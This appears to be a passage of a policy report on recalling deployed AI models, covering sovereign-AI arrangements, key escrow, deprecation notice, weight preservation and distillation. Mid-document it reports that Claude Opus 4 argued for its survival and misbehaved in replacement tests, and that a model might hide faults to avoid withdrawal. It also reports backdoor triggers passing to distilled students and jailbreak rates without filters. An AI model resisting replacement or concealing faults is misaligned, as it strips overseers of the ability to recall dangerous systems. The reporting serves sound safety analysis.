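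The developer and customer could negotiate how long each key lasts, with longer-lasting keys for customers that can't tolerate an interruption. The developer could also give the customer a sealed emergency key, but a customer that can renew its own copy is no longer subject to recall. A better compromise might be to install an older, well-tested model beside the new one, with a key that lasts for years. When the newer model's key expired, the customer would lose some capability but keep a working service. The developer couldn't recall the older model quickly, so it would have to be confident that model was safe.

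## Governments that want frontier models under local control

The Pentagon feared that an American supplier would switch off its model. A foreign government that depends on the same supplier also has to worry that Washington could order the supplier to do so. Many governments have responded by investing in "sovereign AI". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did much to spread the idea after he told a Paris conference in November 2023 that every country needed to build its own. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveys what companies now sell under that name. It reports that some people use the term to mean self-sufficiency, which the paper describes as practically impossible, while others mean more control over AI systems and continued access to them.

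### Five demands under one name

A request for sovereign AI can contain up to five separate demands, which have very different effects on a recall.

Governments often want data to stay in the country. The host then stores prompts and answers only on domestic disks, while the developer continues to run the model. The developer can still recall the model, but may take longer to notice faults if the rules stop its staff abroad from reading the logs.

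A government may also want the servers in its own country, where police could enter the building and cut off the electricity. This physical control would let the state stop a service but wouldn't help it keep one running, because a developer that administers the servers over a network can stop a model in Frankfurt as easily as one in Virginia.

If a government asks for local staff to run the service, the developer's power to recall the model depends on who employs them. Staff at the developer's subsidiary will normally carry out an order from head office unless a domestic court forbids it. If an independent domestic company holds the only administrator accounts, the developer has to ask that company to stop the model, just as Anthropic has to ask AWS to remove Claude from Bedrock.

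Custody of the weights gives a government much more control. A state with a usable copy and enough processors can run the model regardless of what the developer or the US government decides. The developer cannot control that copy unless it regularly needs new keys.

Finally, a government may want a legal right to keep using the model after a dispute. If it has this right but no copy of the model, the developer can still stop the service, and the government can only claim damages. A government that has a copy can keep running the model without the right, but it risks a lawsuit. If it has both the copy and the right, the developer has no legal or technical way to recall the model.

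A company can sell local data, servers and staff as sovereign AI. These arrangements protect customers from some things, such as foreign requests for their files, but they would not have kept Fable 5 running in June if the operator had obeyed the American order.

### The reaction abroad to the June suspension

Anthropic had given about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries access to Mythos 5 before it withdrew the model on 12 June, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. The organisations worked in fields such as energy, water and health, and used the model to look for security flaws. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* collects politicians' reactions to the withdrawal. Al Carns, who had just resigned as Britain's armed forces minister, complained that British researchers, companies and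 hospitals had all been working with Anthropic's most advanced model when a foreign government turned it off. Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for European affairs, said Europe could not remain an open market that depends on technology controlled elsewhere.

The European Commission's spokesman on technological sovereignty, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" and that the suspension showed a need to diversify. Chan (2026) notes in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* that Canada had announced a plan earlier in June to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies. The Commission had also unveiled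 its technological sovereignty package before the suspension. The movement was therefore already under way when the suspension gave supporters a real example of what they had been warning about.

The leaders of the G7 countries met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June, the week after the suspension. President Emmanuel Macron thought it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of advanced models, but he called their response "strictly nationalist", according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, asked for close coordination with Washington so that all countries could use the technology. Leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give approved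 countries or companies access to advanced American models, but the summit ended without an agreement on it.

Such a scheme would make access more likely but not secure. The US government would decide who was trusted and could presumably change its mind, as it reserved the right to do in June with its list of approved organisations for Mythos 5.

European researchers disagreed about what to do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models because American ones can be shut off at any time, sometimes for opaque reasons. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute said Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, investment in data centres and credible trade threats. A contract with Anthropic does not bind the American government, so Röttger's plan relies heavily on trade threats. There are reasons to doubt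 Rieck's plan as well. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said in The Decoder that the French developer Mistral had fallen far behind in two years, and that Europe lacked large data centres and enough power generation.

Three months later the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute pre-release access to new models until American officials had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies," according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. By 12 October the administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

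Holding the weights of an existing model would not have helped Britain here. A state that has the weights can keep using that model, but they give it no claim on later ones. The field moves so fast that an old model may lose much of its value within a year or two.

### Who holds the weights in actual arrangements

*OpenAI for Countries* is OpenAI's programme for foreign governments. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 initiatives under it in June 2026, about half of them tied to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. They conclude that OpenAI sells access to its models but not ownership of them, so partner countries can adapt the models to their languages and needs but can't inspect or change the underlying systems. In its security terms for the programme, OpenAI promises that no person or organisation will gain access to its models without OpenAI's direct approval. It also says it will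 review the risks before each new deployment, since some advanced models may be unsuitable for some places.

The first partner was the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a partnership with the Emirati company G42 and several others, made in coordination with the American government. The partners announced in May 2025 that G42 would build the data centre and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. OpenAI now also lets business customers process their requests on chips inside the UAE. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* reports that functions such as checking logins and routing requests may still run elsewhere. If they do, OpenAI could probably block Emirati users through systems outside the country. The Emirati authorities could cut off the data centre, but that would not give them a working model.

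G42's technology chief, Kiril Evtimov, suggested in 2025 that governments use open-source models for some services. "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get," he said (Fortune, 2025).

A developer can also let a partner down before delivering anything. In *Introducing Stargate UK*, OpenAI promised to run its models on British computers, especially for uses "where jurisdiction matters". Meinhardt and colleagues report that OpenAI has since shelved the project on its own initiative.

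In September 2025, OpenAI and the software company SAP announced a service for Germany's public sector that would run on the cloud of SAP's subsidiary Delos, which uses Microsoft's Azure technology. Delos could presumably stop the service, since it runs the cloud. Whether OpenAI could also stop it alone depends on whether OpenAI or Delos administers the model, which the companies did not make clear in their announcement.

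Amazon owns the AWS European Sovereign Cloud through German subsidiaries, and only staff who live in the EU operate it. It is physically separate from Amazon's other data centres. If AWS offers a model there on Bedrock's usual terms, AWS holds the copy, and its European staff would carry out any removal the developer asked for. Meinhardt and colleagues think this structure protects customers from American law less than local ownership does. Their examples of locally owned clouds are two French companies, S3NS, which uses Google's technology and is mostly owned by the defence firm Thales, and Bleu, a joint venture that uses Microsoft's. Local companies run these clouds and control the administrator accounts, so Google and Microsoft have no staff there to give orders to.

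Mistral publishes the weights of some models and sells others for installation on customers' own servers. Because it is a French company, an American order would not bind it in the same way as an American developer, though the French government could issue its own. Some countries build national models from weights that others have published. In India, for example, Sarvam built Sarvam-M on a Mistral model. Neither Mistral nor the French government can withdraw the copy that Sarvam started from.

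| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can stop service |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in the UAE | Apparently OpenAI | OpenAI; the UAE could cut off the site |
| OpenAI for Germany | Unclear | Delos; perhaps also OpenAI |
| A model on AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, on Bedrock's usual terms | AWS | AWS, through its European staff |
| A Mistral model on a government's own servers | The government | The government |
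| A national model built on open weights | Whoever has a copy | Each operator, for its own copies |

A government with local copies of a model's weights still depends on outside suppliers. Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of American export controls on Nvidia's chips. Chips already in the country keep working under such controls, but the state may be unable to replace them or add more. Access to new open models also depends on someone continuing to publish the weights, and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned in The Decoder's report that nobody should count on commercial companies to do so.

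### A safety recall is also a foreign off switch

A government that has lost access to a model may be unable to tell a safety recall from a political one. The June order cited national security and covered all foreigners, regardless of how they used the models. Anthropic thought the fault was minor. A French or Indian official therefore had little evidence that the order made anyone safer, and could reasonably suspect that Washington would use the same power in a trade dispute. Geiping argued that such a shutdown could seriously damage Europe's economy as well as its defences, because companies increasingly build AI into their ordinary work.

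If governments hold their own copies of a model, the developer needs their agreement to recall every copy. Suppose a developer runs 500 copies and ten governments run 50 each, so the developer can stop only half of the copies itself. The developer finds a dangerous fault and stops its own copies within an hour. Nine governments follow within a day, but the tenth refuses. The recall has then reached 95 percent of the copies, and the other 50 keep running for as long as that government chooses.

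Governments can answer that a model under local custody can still be recalled, but by them instead of the developer. If a health ministry learns that its model gives dangerous advice, it has good reason to switch the model off, and it is accountable to the patients. I find this argument persuasive when the harm stays in the country. It is much weaker for a model like Mythos 5, because most victims of a hacking tool may live abroad, and a government might want the model because it is good at hacking. The American government isn't a neutral judge of such models either, since it may want to keep the same abilities for itself.

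At Évian, Macron said nobody would buy American AI if people feared that it could be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Losing customers would give American companies a strong reason to press Washington for restraint. But Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre, as saying that most European businesses still put performance and productivity ahead of sovereignty. Thales and Telefónica both signed cloud deals with Google in May. The deals show how far European companies already depended on American ones, though not how they responded to the suspension, which came later.

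### Escrow, joint control and other compromises

As one compromise, Microsoft and AWS have already committed to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues treat this as an implicit admission that the companies' European services remain exposed to American law. The promise would probably have achieved little in June, because the order took effect at once and a lawsuit would have taken weeks. It's also unclear whether the promise covers a case like Fable 5 on Bedrock, where AWS removed a single model at the developer's request.

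*Escrow* would give a customer state more protection. In ordinary software contracts, a supplier often deposits its source code with a third party, which releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt. A developer could similarly deposit a model's weights, to be released to the state if the developer stopped the service for any reason other than safety. The developer would keep full control of the model until then, but would permanently lose control of any copy released. The state would need a data centre ready to run the model, and that data centre would sit idle or do other work until the release.

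Escrow is difficult when the developer and the state disagree about why the service stopped. If the developer says the model is dangerous and the state says the decision was political, the escrow agent has to judge a question on which Anthropic and the American government could not agree in June. An agent that wrongly sides with the state hands over a dangerous model that the developer has just withdrawn. The agent may also be unable to release the weights, since an American agent would have to obey an American export order, and the American government might not allow a developer to deposit the weights abroad. A mistaken release would do less damage if the model in escrow were an older one.

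With *joint control*, two parties have to agree, but a contract must specify whether they have to agree to run the model or to stop it. Suppose the copy is encrypted and needs a new key every day. If the developer and the state must both approve each key, the developer can stop the model by refusing, so the state still faces a foreign off switch. If either can issue the key, the state can run the model for as long as it likes. Adding a neutral body gives a more balanced result:

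| Who must approve the next key | Can the developer stop the model alone? | Can the state keep it running alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer and the state | Yes | No |
| Either the developer or the state | No | Yes |
| Any two of the developer, the state and a neutral body | No | No |

In a dispute, the neutral body decides. Cryptographers can enforce this by splitting a secret into three parts, any two of which can reconstruct it. But the state still has the machines, and a capable state might break their protections and extract the weights.

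The neutral body would also need time to decide. In the earlier example with 24-hour keys, detection took 48 hours and the decision 6, so an outside copy could run for at most 78 hours. If the neutral body took another 24 hours, the limit would rise to 102 hours. The body would need technical staff and would have to be outside the control of both governments. At Évian, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum to provide impartial analysis of models' capabilities and risks. He did not suggest giving it keys, but a forum with that expertise could hold the third part.

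A simpler idea is for the developer to promise in the contract to recall a government's model only on *listed safety grounds*, such as proven help with biological weapons. The jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic and others are drafting could supply part of the list. The promise would protect a customer from a developer that wanted to use recall to raise prices or punish criticism. It would not have prevented the June order, because the contract would not have bound the American government.

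A list of grounds for recall can also miss a fault that nobody has foreseen. OpenAI had no test for flattery before it released the GPT-4o update in 2025, so a contract written then might well have left flattery out. The developer could ask for a general clause on "other serious risks", but the two sides would then argue about what it covered.

*Guaranteed notice* would give a state time to move its services to another model. Thirty days would be sensible when a developer wanted to drop a model for commercial reasons. But if the model had a dangerous fault, thirty days' notice would keep it in use for about 155 times as long as Anthropic took to withdraw Fable 5 after the written order. A workable clause would therefore need an exception for emergencies, and the American government treated the June case as one. Even so, a state could ask to keep the model for a short list of essential users,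 such as hospitals, while everyone else lost access at once.

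## Retirement schedules, pinned versions and promises to preserve weights

Developers regularly switch off old models and publish rules on how much warning they will give. OpenAI already promises ordinary business customers more than thirty days' notice, so a government that bargained for thirty days would get less than they do. Developers also let customers stay on a fixed version of a model, and Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models for as long as the company exists. A developer that has made such promises can still switch off a hosted model in minutes, though it may break them by doing so.

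### Notice before a shutdown

*Deprecation* is a developer's announcement that it will switch a model off, and *retirement* is the shutdown itself. The model keeps working during the notice period between the two. AWS calls a model in this period "Legacy".

Developers retire most models for reasons unrelated to danger. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 15 models that the company shut off on 23 July 2026. The table shows the notice that OpenAI promised in November 2026 and Microsoft promised in May, and the terms in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and AWS's *Model lifecycle* and *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*.

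| Service | Minimum notice | Stated exception for safety or law |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 6 months; 3 months for specialised and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Yes, for safety or compliance |
| Anthropic's API | 60 days | None |
| Microsoft Azure | 60 days; 30 days for previews | Yes, for compliance or security |
| Amazon Bedrock, models launched before 7 September 2026 | 6 months, and at least 12 months on the platform | None |
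| Amazon Bedrock, later models | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Only for GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's terms |

OpenAI and Microsoft decide for themselves what counts as a safety or security concern, so their exceptions give them wide discretion. The policies without an exception did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing Fable 5 three days after its launch. Strictly speaking, Anthropic broke no promise about retirement, because it only suspended the model and still lists it as staying in service until at least 9 June 2027. But "at least 12 months" did not guarantee customers uninterrupted service.

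AWS's contract may also be less strict than its retirement schedule. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause that lets AWS discontinue any Bedrock model "at any time with notice".

Customers do not always get the published notice period. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut off its remaining main versions of GPT-4o, along with GPT-4.1, on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice for models that appear to qualify for six, and the announcement gives no reason. In August OpenAI had also promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" when safety forced an early retirement, but it had removed that sentence by November.

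Cloud partners set their own retirement dates. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 on its own API on 15 June 2026, but AWS kept it on Bedrock in most Regions until 14 October. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, and AWS scheduled its end in Canada for 27 November 2026, 16 months later. If someone had found a dangerous fault in the model during those months, Anthropic would have had to ask AWS to remove it. Anthropic now distinguishes between a version of Claude on Google Cloud that it manages and one that Google manages, and Google sets the retirement dates for the latter.

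Some copies of a model may still be running after its retirement date. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its public shutdown. AWS allows for private arrangements between a customer and the model's developer, but Microsoft grants no extensions.

### What a pinned customer receives

*Version pinning* lets a customer keep using one fixed version of a model, usually by putting a dated name in the software that sends the requests. A customer who asks for "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" gets the version of 6 August 2024 every time. But the developer can point some undated names at a newer version whenever it likes.

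Customers pin a version because an improved model can break a product that works. An insurer that has tested one version on ten thousand old claims does not want the weights to change afterward. Pinning also protects customers from the developer's mistakes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the GPT-4o in ChatGPT flatter users, then rolled it back. A business pinned to a 2024 version was unaffected by either change.

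Pinning also delays repairs, because a fault fixed by training new weights is fixed only in a new version, and pinned customers keep the fault until they move. On Azure, Microsoft promises fixed weights for every model that has left preview. Customers of its standard service can have Microsoft move them automatically when a new default version appears, only when their version retires, or never. If they choose never, their software stops working on the retirement date. Customers who are moved automatically may get a very different model, as when Microsoft replaced two versions of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 in March 2026.

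A host can change a filter even for customers on a pinned version, because the filter runs beside the model on the host's servers. Fable 5 kept its name when it returned in July with its new classifier, but it refused coding requests it had previously answered. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, like their predecessors, are one model with different safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

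Filters work best on faults that show up in a single request or answer, such as instructions for making a weapon. Flattery is harder to filter because it can appear in any answer. OpenAI reduced it in 2025 by changing ChatGPT's standing instructions, but API customers mostly write their own, so a developer is less able to fix the problem for them this way.

Pinning also requires customers to trust the developer, which still holds the weights and could serve different ones under the same dated name. Customers would have only the model's answers from which to judge whether this had happened. Anthropic's original plan for hidden limits on Fable 5 would have changed the model's behaviour without changing its name.

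### A flaw with six months of service left

Suppose a developer announces that a version will retire in 180 days. The next day, the developer learns that this version sometimes reads a child's weight in pounds as kilograms when calculating a dose of medicine. Pinned customers send it a million requests a day, of which 100 trigger the flaw. A corrected version is available, but these customers have not tested it.

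The developer can build a filter in two days that catches 95 percent of the faulty answers and also blocks one sound request in a thousand. If traffic stays constant until the shutdown, its choices compare as follows:

| Response | Faulty answers that reach users | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise and do nothing | 18,000 | None beyond the flaw |
| Filter after 2 days, retire on schedule | 1,090 | 178,000 sound requests blocked |
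| Filter after 2 days, retire after 14 days | 260 | 12,000 sound requests blocked, 166 days of service lost |
| Withdraw after 6 hours | 25 | All requests fail until customers move |

The filter removes 94 percent of the faulty answers while keeping the promise of six months' notice. Cutting the notice to two weeks prevents another 830 faulty answers, but customers then have to test a replacement in a hurry and may introduce new faults. Immediate withdrawal does best if only faulty answers are counted, but it also stops the hospital software that was getting doses right.

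If the worst result is a wrong dose that a pharmacist would probably catch, using the filter and keeping the original retirement date looks reasonable. If a single bad answer could give someone a working pathogen, 260 faulty answers are far too many, and the developer should withdraw the model at once. OpenAI's and Microsoft's exceptions would allow that. A developer that had promised only 60 days' notice would be breaking a smaller commitment. If it kept the filter in place and retired the model after 60 days, 490 faulty answers would get through.

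Careful customers would leave early, so traffic would not stay constant. The customers who stayed would include those who never read the warning, and they may be the least likely to check a dose.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users were fond of GPT-4o's warm manner and protested. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Businesses that used GPT-4o through the API kept access to it throughout.

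In November 2025 OpenAI gave API customers three months' notice that it would remove "chatgpt-4o-latest", the chat version of GPT-4o. It had not yet scheduled the removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that OpenAI announced that retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, while enterprise customers kept limited access until 3 April. Ordinary ChatGPT users therefore had 15 days' warning. The long notice periods cover the API, so people who talk to a chatbot have much weaker promises than companies that build on the model.

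The model itself did not disappear in February. The dates below come from OpenAI, Microsoft and AI CERTs.

| Where GPT-4o was available | End of service |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 |
| OpenAI's API, chat version | 17 February 2026 |
| Azure's standard service, versions of May and August 2024 | 31 March 2026 |
| ChatGPT, limited enterprise access | 3 April 2026 |
| OpenAI's API, version of May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
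| OpenAI's API, versions of August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 |
| Azure, customers' fine-tuned copies of the August 2024 version | 1 October 2027 |

So a model that the public saw retired in February 2026 will still be running, in altered form, more than a year and a half later. OpenAI apparently retired GPT-5.5 in a similar way in October 2026. It removed the model from ChatGPT, but a month later it had not set a date for ending API access.

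OpenAI lost little by giving in to the protests of August 2025 and restoring GPT-4o, which it had removed to simplify its product. Restoring the model was technically easy because OpenAI still had the weights. If OpenAI had removed the model because it was harming people, the same protests would have pushed the company to restore something harmful, and some of the people most attached to the model might have been the ones it was harming.

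### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic pledged to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. The Decoder reported that Anthropic repeats the commitment in Claude's constitution, its document setting out how the model should behave.

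Some of the reasons are practical. Users lose a model they prefer when a newer one replaces it, and researchers can no longer compare old models with new ones. Anthropic also gives a safety reason. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it no ethical option, it misbehaved in ways that Anthropic found concerning.

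This matters for recall because a model trying to avoid replacement might hide its faults from the people deciding whether to withdraw it. Anthropic tries to train this resistance away, and its constitution tells Claude not to use lies, sabotage or escape to stop Anthropic from pausing it. Keeping the weights is supposed to help by making retirement less final. That could work only if the model knew about the pledge and believed it. The announcement reports no test of whether the pledge changes behaviour.

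Anthropic's last reason is concern for the models themselves, which it thinks might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. It calls this its most speculative reason. It now interviews each model before retirement and stores the record with the weights, without promising to do what the model asks. In a trial run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement, but asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users who had come to value a particular model.

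Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it kept available to paying subscribers, and on request through the API, after retiring it on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company also gave the model a newsletter because the model had said in its interviews that it wanted to keep sharing its "musings". Anthropic concedes in the update that the setting of an interview can bias a model's answers. The Decoder complained in *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* that the line between philosophical caution and marketing was getting blurrier. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

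### Storing a model is cheaper than serving it

The pledge covers storing the weights, which does not let customers keep using the model. Anthropic says it doesn't keep every model in service because the cost and complexity rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Storing a model costs far less than serving it. The largest Llama 3.1 model fits on one ordinary hard drive, but the processors to run it cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

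Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the pledge as going beyond anything he had seen from other developers, but said that preserving some practical form of access was the harder task. A commenter on the post doubted the argument about cost, since OpenAI offers about a hundred models through its API. But OpenAI has been removing dozens of them, which suggests that it also finds them expensive. Another commenter pointed out that an old model may also need old software. A developer that wants to be able to revive a model should therefore store the software that runs it along with the weights.

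Preserving a model's weights lets its developer reverse a mistaken withdrawal, as the return of Fable 5 showed. It also lets researchers study faults discovered later. If they discovered a new kind of hidden behaviour in 2028, they could check whether models from 2026 had it, and perhaps work out which change in training introduced it.

But a stored copy can be stolen, and it would still work no matter how long ago the developer retired the model. The announcement makes no exception for released models that Anthropic withdraws because they are dangerous, so the pledge would oblige the company to keep the weights an attacker would most want. By December 2026 Anthropic had retired 20 versions of Claude. The early ones are too weak to be worth much to a thief, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 will eventually be retired too, and Anthropic will have to guard their weights for as long as the company exists.

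## Copying a hosted model's abilities by training on its outputs

Even if a developer keeps its model's weights secure, other developers can train their own models on the answers it gives. In *distillation*, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher) until it acquires similar abilities. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. If a rival distils a model without permission, the rival then has a model that the teacher's developer can't recall.

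### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. In the original form of distillation, the student trains on all of those probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 8 percent and Melbourne 2 percent. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

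$$L = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

where $q_k$ is the teacher's probability for token $k$ and $p_k$ is the student's. If the student gives the three cities 60, 30 and 10 percent, the loss is 0.60 (using natural logarithms). It reaches its minimum of 0.38 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

The probabilities that a teacher model assigns to wrong answers also help to train a student model. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a picture of a BMW, which a good model is far more likely to mistake for a garbage truck than for a carrot. A student trained to match these relative probabilities learns how the teacher generalises.

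Hinton and his colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made only 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training pictures. After they corrected one badly set parameter, it still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large network gave to 3 for pictures of other digits.

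### When the API returns only text

Customers of a hosted model usually receive the finished text without the full probabilities. The student's developer then treats the teacher's answers as examples to imitate. For $N$ questions $x_n$ with answers $y_n$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j}\log p(y_{n,j}\mid x_n,\ y_{n,<j})$$

where $y_{n,j}$ is the $j$-th token of answer $n$ and $y_{n,<j}$ is everything before it. Reducing this loss means maximising the likelihood that the student gives to the teacher's answers.

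The student learns nothing about Sydney from a single answer of "Canberra". But if someone asked the teacher the same question many times, "Sydney" would come up in about 8 percent of answers, and the average loss would approach the loss in the first formula. Kim and Rush (2016) note this connection between sampled text and the teacher's full distribution in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. A student can therefore learn the same thing from text alone, but it needs more answers.

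Training on a model's text can even work better than training on its probabilities. Kim and Rush trained small translation models on the best translation their teacher model could find for each sentence. From English to German, these models did better than ones trained to match the teacher's probabilities word by word.

*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) found a larger loss from having only text. The experiment measured how much students picked up of a hidden trigger behaviour planted in their teacher models. Text-only students showed 77 percent of the effect of full distillation in a test on Qwen models and 49 percent in one on Llama models. These percentages describe a planted behaviour, so they are weak evidence about abilities such as coding. But they suggest that a student can inherit a hidden fault, and the student's owner may keep running it after the developer has recalled the teacher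 for that fault.

### Why the copy survives a recall

A student model has its own weights, stored on its owner's machines. If the teacher's developer withdraws the teacher, nobody can collect new answers from it, but the answers already collected and the students already trained on them are unaffected. If a student's owner publishes its weights, the owner can't recall the student either.

The student also lacks any filters that the teacher's developer runs on its servers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that in DeepSeek's own tests with jailbreaks, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9 percent of the time without its external filter and 4.3 percent with it. Anyone can download R1 and run it without the filter. A student can learn the refusals trained into its teacher, but only to the extent that the student's developer includes them in the training data.

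### Style and ability in early copies

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens. Their broad collection of ChatGPT conversations came from public sources, so they didn't need OpenAI's API to gather it. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the trained models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

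But the student models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. They did no better on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving than before the training, and sometimes did worse. In one example, a student model gave a completely wrong answer to a technical question in ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style.

Copying one narrow skill worked much better. After training on about 6,000 questions and answers on facts from Wikipedia, the student models came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would require either an enormous, varied set of its answers or a stronger starting model.

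DeepSeek had both when it distilled R1 in January 2025. It trained existing Qwen and Llama models on 804,745 examples from its own models, averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. Many examples included the reasoning behind the answer. The table compares percentage scores on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

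| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion weights | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights, trained without a teacher | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

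The 32-billion-weight student is about a twentieth of R1's size, yet it reached 91 percent of R1's score in mathematics and 87 percent in the other two subjects. The student, which learned from R1's outputs, also did far better than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever leads to correct answers.

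DeepSeek had advantages that an outsider would lack, since it could read the teacher's full reasoning and generate as many answers as it liked.

### How close students get to frontier teachers

*The Distillation Game* (May 2026) comes closer to an outsider's position. It trained a small Llama model on text from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On grade-school mathematics, the Llama model's score rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent, depending on which model supplied the text, compared with 3 percent after training on questions and answers without any working. On the harder MATH test, it scored 12 to 16 percent when trained with the working and 11 percent without. It may therefore have learned mainly to write out its steps, which is enough for simple problems but not for difficult ones.

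A student that is already competent can gain less from imitation. *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) had several frontier models write Python programs and kept only those that passed hidden tests. Competent coding models trained to imitate these programs failed to improve or got worse. They improved with reinforcement learning on the same curriculum, where the tests determined the reward. A teacher's outputs can therefore provide useful problems and tests even to a student that gains nothing from copying the solutions.

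In agent work, where a model uses tools over many steps, a student can pick up the teacher's methods. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 32-billion-parameter student trained on records of Claude fixing software. The student used every type of action the teacher did, but with less variety in its choices. Its successful attempts shared 20.4 percent of the teacher's patterns of tool use and its failed attempts shared 19.3 percent, so resembling the teacher had little to do with success.

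These experiments mostly used small student models, so they do not show how close a large developer could get to a frontier model by distilling it. Outside comparisons of finished models do not show this either, because they can't isolate how much of a model's ability came from distillation. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as not quite as capable as the leading American models but much cheaper, and presents the role of distillation as speculation.

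For recall, it matters whether dangerous abilities transfer along with useful ones. Fable 5's classifiers block most requests about hacking and biological weapons, so a rival would collect few examples of either. The students in the 2023 experiments did not improve at tasks with few examples in their training data, which suggests that blocking these answers also protects against copying the abilities behind them. But the digit experiment shows that a student can learn something it has never seen if it has the teacher's probabilities. General coding skill is also useful for hacking, even if every training example was harmless.

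### Accusations against Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions.

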